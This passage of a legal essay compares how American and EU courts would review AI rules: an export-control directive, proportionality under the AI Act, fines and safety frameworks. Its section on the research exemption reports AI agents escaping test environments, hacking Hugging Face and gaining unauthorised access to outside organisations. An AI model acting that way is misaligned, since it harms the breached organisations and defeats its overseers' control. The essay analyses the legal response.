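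The most promising legal challenge to the directive is that export law does not authorise it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports for national security reasons. It defines an export as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. When a customer in Paris uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers and the customer receives only the answers. The government could argue that access to a sufficiently capable model still transfers technology, because it can give a foreign hacker the skills of an expert. A court would decide which reading is best, but the directive's exact legal basis is uncertain because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, the government has not released it.

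The Supreme Court's tariff decision of February 2026, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, gives some idea of how the justices might divide. Six held that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise Trump's tariffs. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) explains that only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented and would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs or national security.

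Del Terzo thinks the government has a better case on exports than it had on tariffs. Congress wrote the 2018 law specifically for export controls, and the president has some independent authority over military technology. That authority is weaker for civilian products. A directive that in practice cut American customers off from a chatbot looks even less like an export control, though the government could respond that the company chose to cut them off.

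A developer would have trouble getting a court to hear these arguments. The 2018 law exempts export decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its powers. The best due process precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). The president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site, and a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, even in a national security case.

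The free-speech argument would rest on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. Police officers then visited the distributors to check what they had done. The Supreme Court treated these supposedly voluntary requests as censorship without safeguards. The government would reply that it tests AI models for dangerous capabilities rather than opinions, and that it may ask companies for help. But a request for early access sounds less voluntary two weeks after the government forced a competitor to withdraw its best models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue could later demand changes to what its models say.

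Congress could replace the practice with a statute that specifies which models need review and what danger justifies a refusal. The statute should also require a decision within a fixed time, with written reasons and prompt access to a court, and forbid conditions about a model's political views. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an affected company, objected to the June directive but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process.

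## The proportionality test in European Union law

American developers that offer their models in Europe also have to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as a regulation, so it binds companies in all 27 member states without further legislation. A developer that challenged the Act would argue that it is disproportionate, whereas in an American court it would argue over levels of scrutiny.

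The proportionality test has three steps. A court first asks whether a measure is suitable, meaning that it helps achieve a legitimate aim. It then asks whether the measure is necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work as well. Finally, it asks whether the burden is fair in relation to the aim.

Suppose the EU made developers hand over copies of their model weights so that officials could test them. The rule would be suitable but probably not necessary, because officials could run the same tests on the developer's own computers. Requiring developers to repeat every test daily might be the only way to catch certain rare faults, but that rule could still fail the last step if it cost far too much for the safety it added.

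### Where the test comes from and how strictly courts apply it

The proportionality principle in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union limits EU action to what is necessary to achieve the Treaties' objectives. The Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal force as the Treaties. Under its Article 52(1), a law may limit a Charter right only if it is proportionate, leaves the essence of the right intact, and either serves a general interest or protects other people's rights.

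The EU's Court of Justice applies the test more strictly in some cases than in others. In *Fedesa* (1990), makers of veterinary drugs challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, arguing that informing consumers would have been enough. The Court upheld the ban because, where lawmakers have to make political and economic choices, it strikes down a measure only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate". The Court was much stricter in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), which concerned a law requiring telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's calls and emails for at least six months. The Court struck down that law because it covered people with no link to crime and set no clear limits on who could see the records.

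This range resembles the American tiers of review, from rational basis to strict scrutiny. But EU judges adjust their strictness by degrees, mainly according to how seriously a law interferes with a right.

Under the precautionary principle, the EU legislature may act against a serious risk before scientists have settled how large the risk is. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court relied on this principle to uphold limits on a metallic fuel additive, and it also upheld a duty to label fuel containing it. The EU could defend rules to prevent AI catastrophes in the same way, though it would need some scientific basis for fearing them.

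### The rights a provider could invoke

A provider, the Act's term for a developer that offers a model, would probably first invoke the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter. Almost any regulation limits this freedom, so the Court lets legislatures restrict it widely. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court upheld an EU rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive rights to show football matches give a rival access to short news extracts and charge no more than the technical cost of providing them.

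Sky could not rely on the right to property in Article 17 either, because the EU had adopted the rule before Sky signed its contract. American law treats notice similarly, as in *Monsanto*, a case about pesticide data. The Court of Justice also protects business secrets as a general principle of EU law. The AI Act leaves less room for a claim based on that principle, because it requires officials to keep the trade secrets they receive confidential.

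Article 11 protects freedom of expression, but it protects companies less from disclosure rules than the First Amendment does. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court upheld health warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs, as well as a ban on certain promotional statements on the packs, even accurate ones. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, blocked a warning that would have filled 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks.

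### The Act's duties for the most capable models

The Act's strictest rules on models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. California's threshold is ten times higher.

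Computing power is a rough measure of danger, so a provider could argue that the threshold burdens harmless models unnecessarily. The Act lets it make that argument to the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may then submit evidence that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as presenting systemic risk.

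This procedure makes the threshold much easier to defend as proportionate, although the provider has to prove its case. Article 52 lets a provider whose model the Commission has designated ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but gives no such right to a provider whose model crossed the computing threshold. That gap will matter more as once-exceptional capabilities become ordinary, unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold.

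RGPD's *Article 55* requires providers in this class to test their models and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Providers must also secure their models and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm. These duties would probably pass the proportionality test because the Act gives providers considerable choice of method, and the Commission would be unlikely to learn of a dangerous failure in time unless the company reported it.

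A large fine for a small breach would be more vulnerable to a proportionality challenge. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. A company with €100 million in turnover could be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

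The Commission must therefore consider proportionality again when it sets each fine, taking account of how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also give the provider a chance to respond to its preliminary findings. EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that contests a fine can also argue that the underlying duty is invalid.

### Reasonableness in the Act and the code

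The Act uses several ideas from negligence law. Its definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, require providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Commission can also fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach.

A 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), comes even closer to a duty of reasonable care. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. If a system was not designed for that purpose, the ban applies only when such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The EU ban would be easier to defend than Minnesota's nudification law under either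 legal system, because it allows for consent and a careful company can comply without preventing every abuse.

The code of practice uses a different standard, acceptable risk. Signatories promise to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are "acceptable" (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). (Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.) Each company sets its own criteria, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can question them.

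Acceptable risk and reasonable care can lead to different results. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution worth its cost and still estimates a 2% chance that its model will help someone build a biological weapon. The developer may have satisfied the Hand formula for reasonable care, but it should not release the model if its criteria set the limit at 1%. If the chance were 0.5%, the criteria would allow the release, but the Hand formula would still require the developer to add a cheap safeguard that cut the risk further. The code's standard is therefore closer to SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk than to its duty of care.

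Unlike a jury in a negligence case, the AI Office can act before any harm occurs, but its fines compensate nobody.

### Whether the research exemption covers escaped agents

In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both cases. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

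The Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, so that it would not protect research aimed at improving a commercial product. Article 2(8) is more useful to companies because it exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service.

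Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces both statements and reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

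The text gives the official's theory little support, because Article 2(8) does not end the exemption when a test goes wrong. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing that a company carries out outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent's accidental breakout does not fit that definition well.

The Commission can better argue from the duty to reduce risks that stem from a model's development. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that this duty applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. If a company later sold the tested model in the EU, the Commission could say that the company had not properly assessed the risks of developing it. The argument is much weaker if the company never released the model there.

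The exemption might also have ended before the escape if the company's staff were already using the model in their work. Pistillo argues that a company can put a system into service by making it available to its own employees. An introductory passage in the Act makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer could respond that the Act refers to a provider's own use *in the Union*, and that its employees used the model only in San Francisco.

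Proportionality favours enforcing the Act against experiments only when they harm outsiders. The Charter protects scientific research, and applying the whole Act to every experiment would burden work that endangers nobody. But proportionality limits the Commission's powers and cannot give it one that the Act withholds. EU law also requires rules that carry penalties to be clear, much as American vagueness doctrine does, so a company could object to a fine based on a contested reading of the exemption. The company could not rely on its lawyers' advice alone, since the Court held in *Schenker* (2013) that mistaken legal advice does not excuse a breach of competition law.

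The Commission had opened no formal investigation by December 6. Bloomberg reported that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

American law fills some of this gap, since negligence liability does not require a sale and SB 53 covers internal use. But a hack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported in California, where developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

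### A published safety framework under both systems

An EU law modelled on SB 53 would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, with trade secrets removed. This would go further than the current code, under which signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

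| Issue | EU court | American court |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | How seriously the duty interferes with business freedom and expression | Whether the text is commercial speech, and whether it is factual and uncontroversial |
| Uncertainty about the danger | Helps the legislature if the fear has some scientific basis | Hurts the state under strict scrutiny |
| Framework describing the company's own practices | Probably valid | Probably valid |
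| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Probably valid | Uncertain |

In the EU, publication would be suitable because outside experts could spot weak commitments. Necessity would be harder to show, since the AI Office can already read the frameworks in private. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court struck down a rule that opened information about companies' owners to the general public, because limiting access to people with a legitimate interest would have intruded less on the owners' privacy. But that case concerned individuals, whereas a safety framework describes a company's practices. The EU could also argue that a small office cannot replace scrutiny by hundreds of independent researchers. The publication requirement would probably survive, especially with the redactions.

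American courts may review the risk summaries more strictly than EU courts because, under the First Amendment, forcing a company to express an opinion is an injury in itself. The Charter also protects expression, but it commits the EU to high levels of health and consumer protection, so EU judges have constitutional interests to weigh on both sides.

The EU test can be more demanding than the US test when a law requires a company to disclose plain facts about a product. The lenient *Zauderer* test would not require California to show that a confidential report to the state would work less well than publication. An EU court could ask the legislature to explain why it had not chosen the confidential report.
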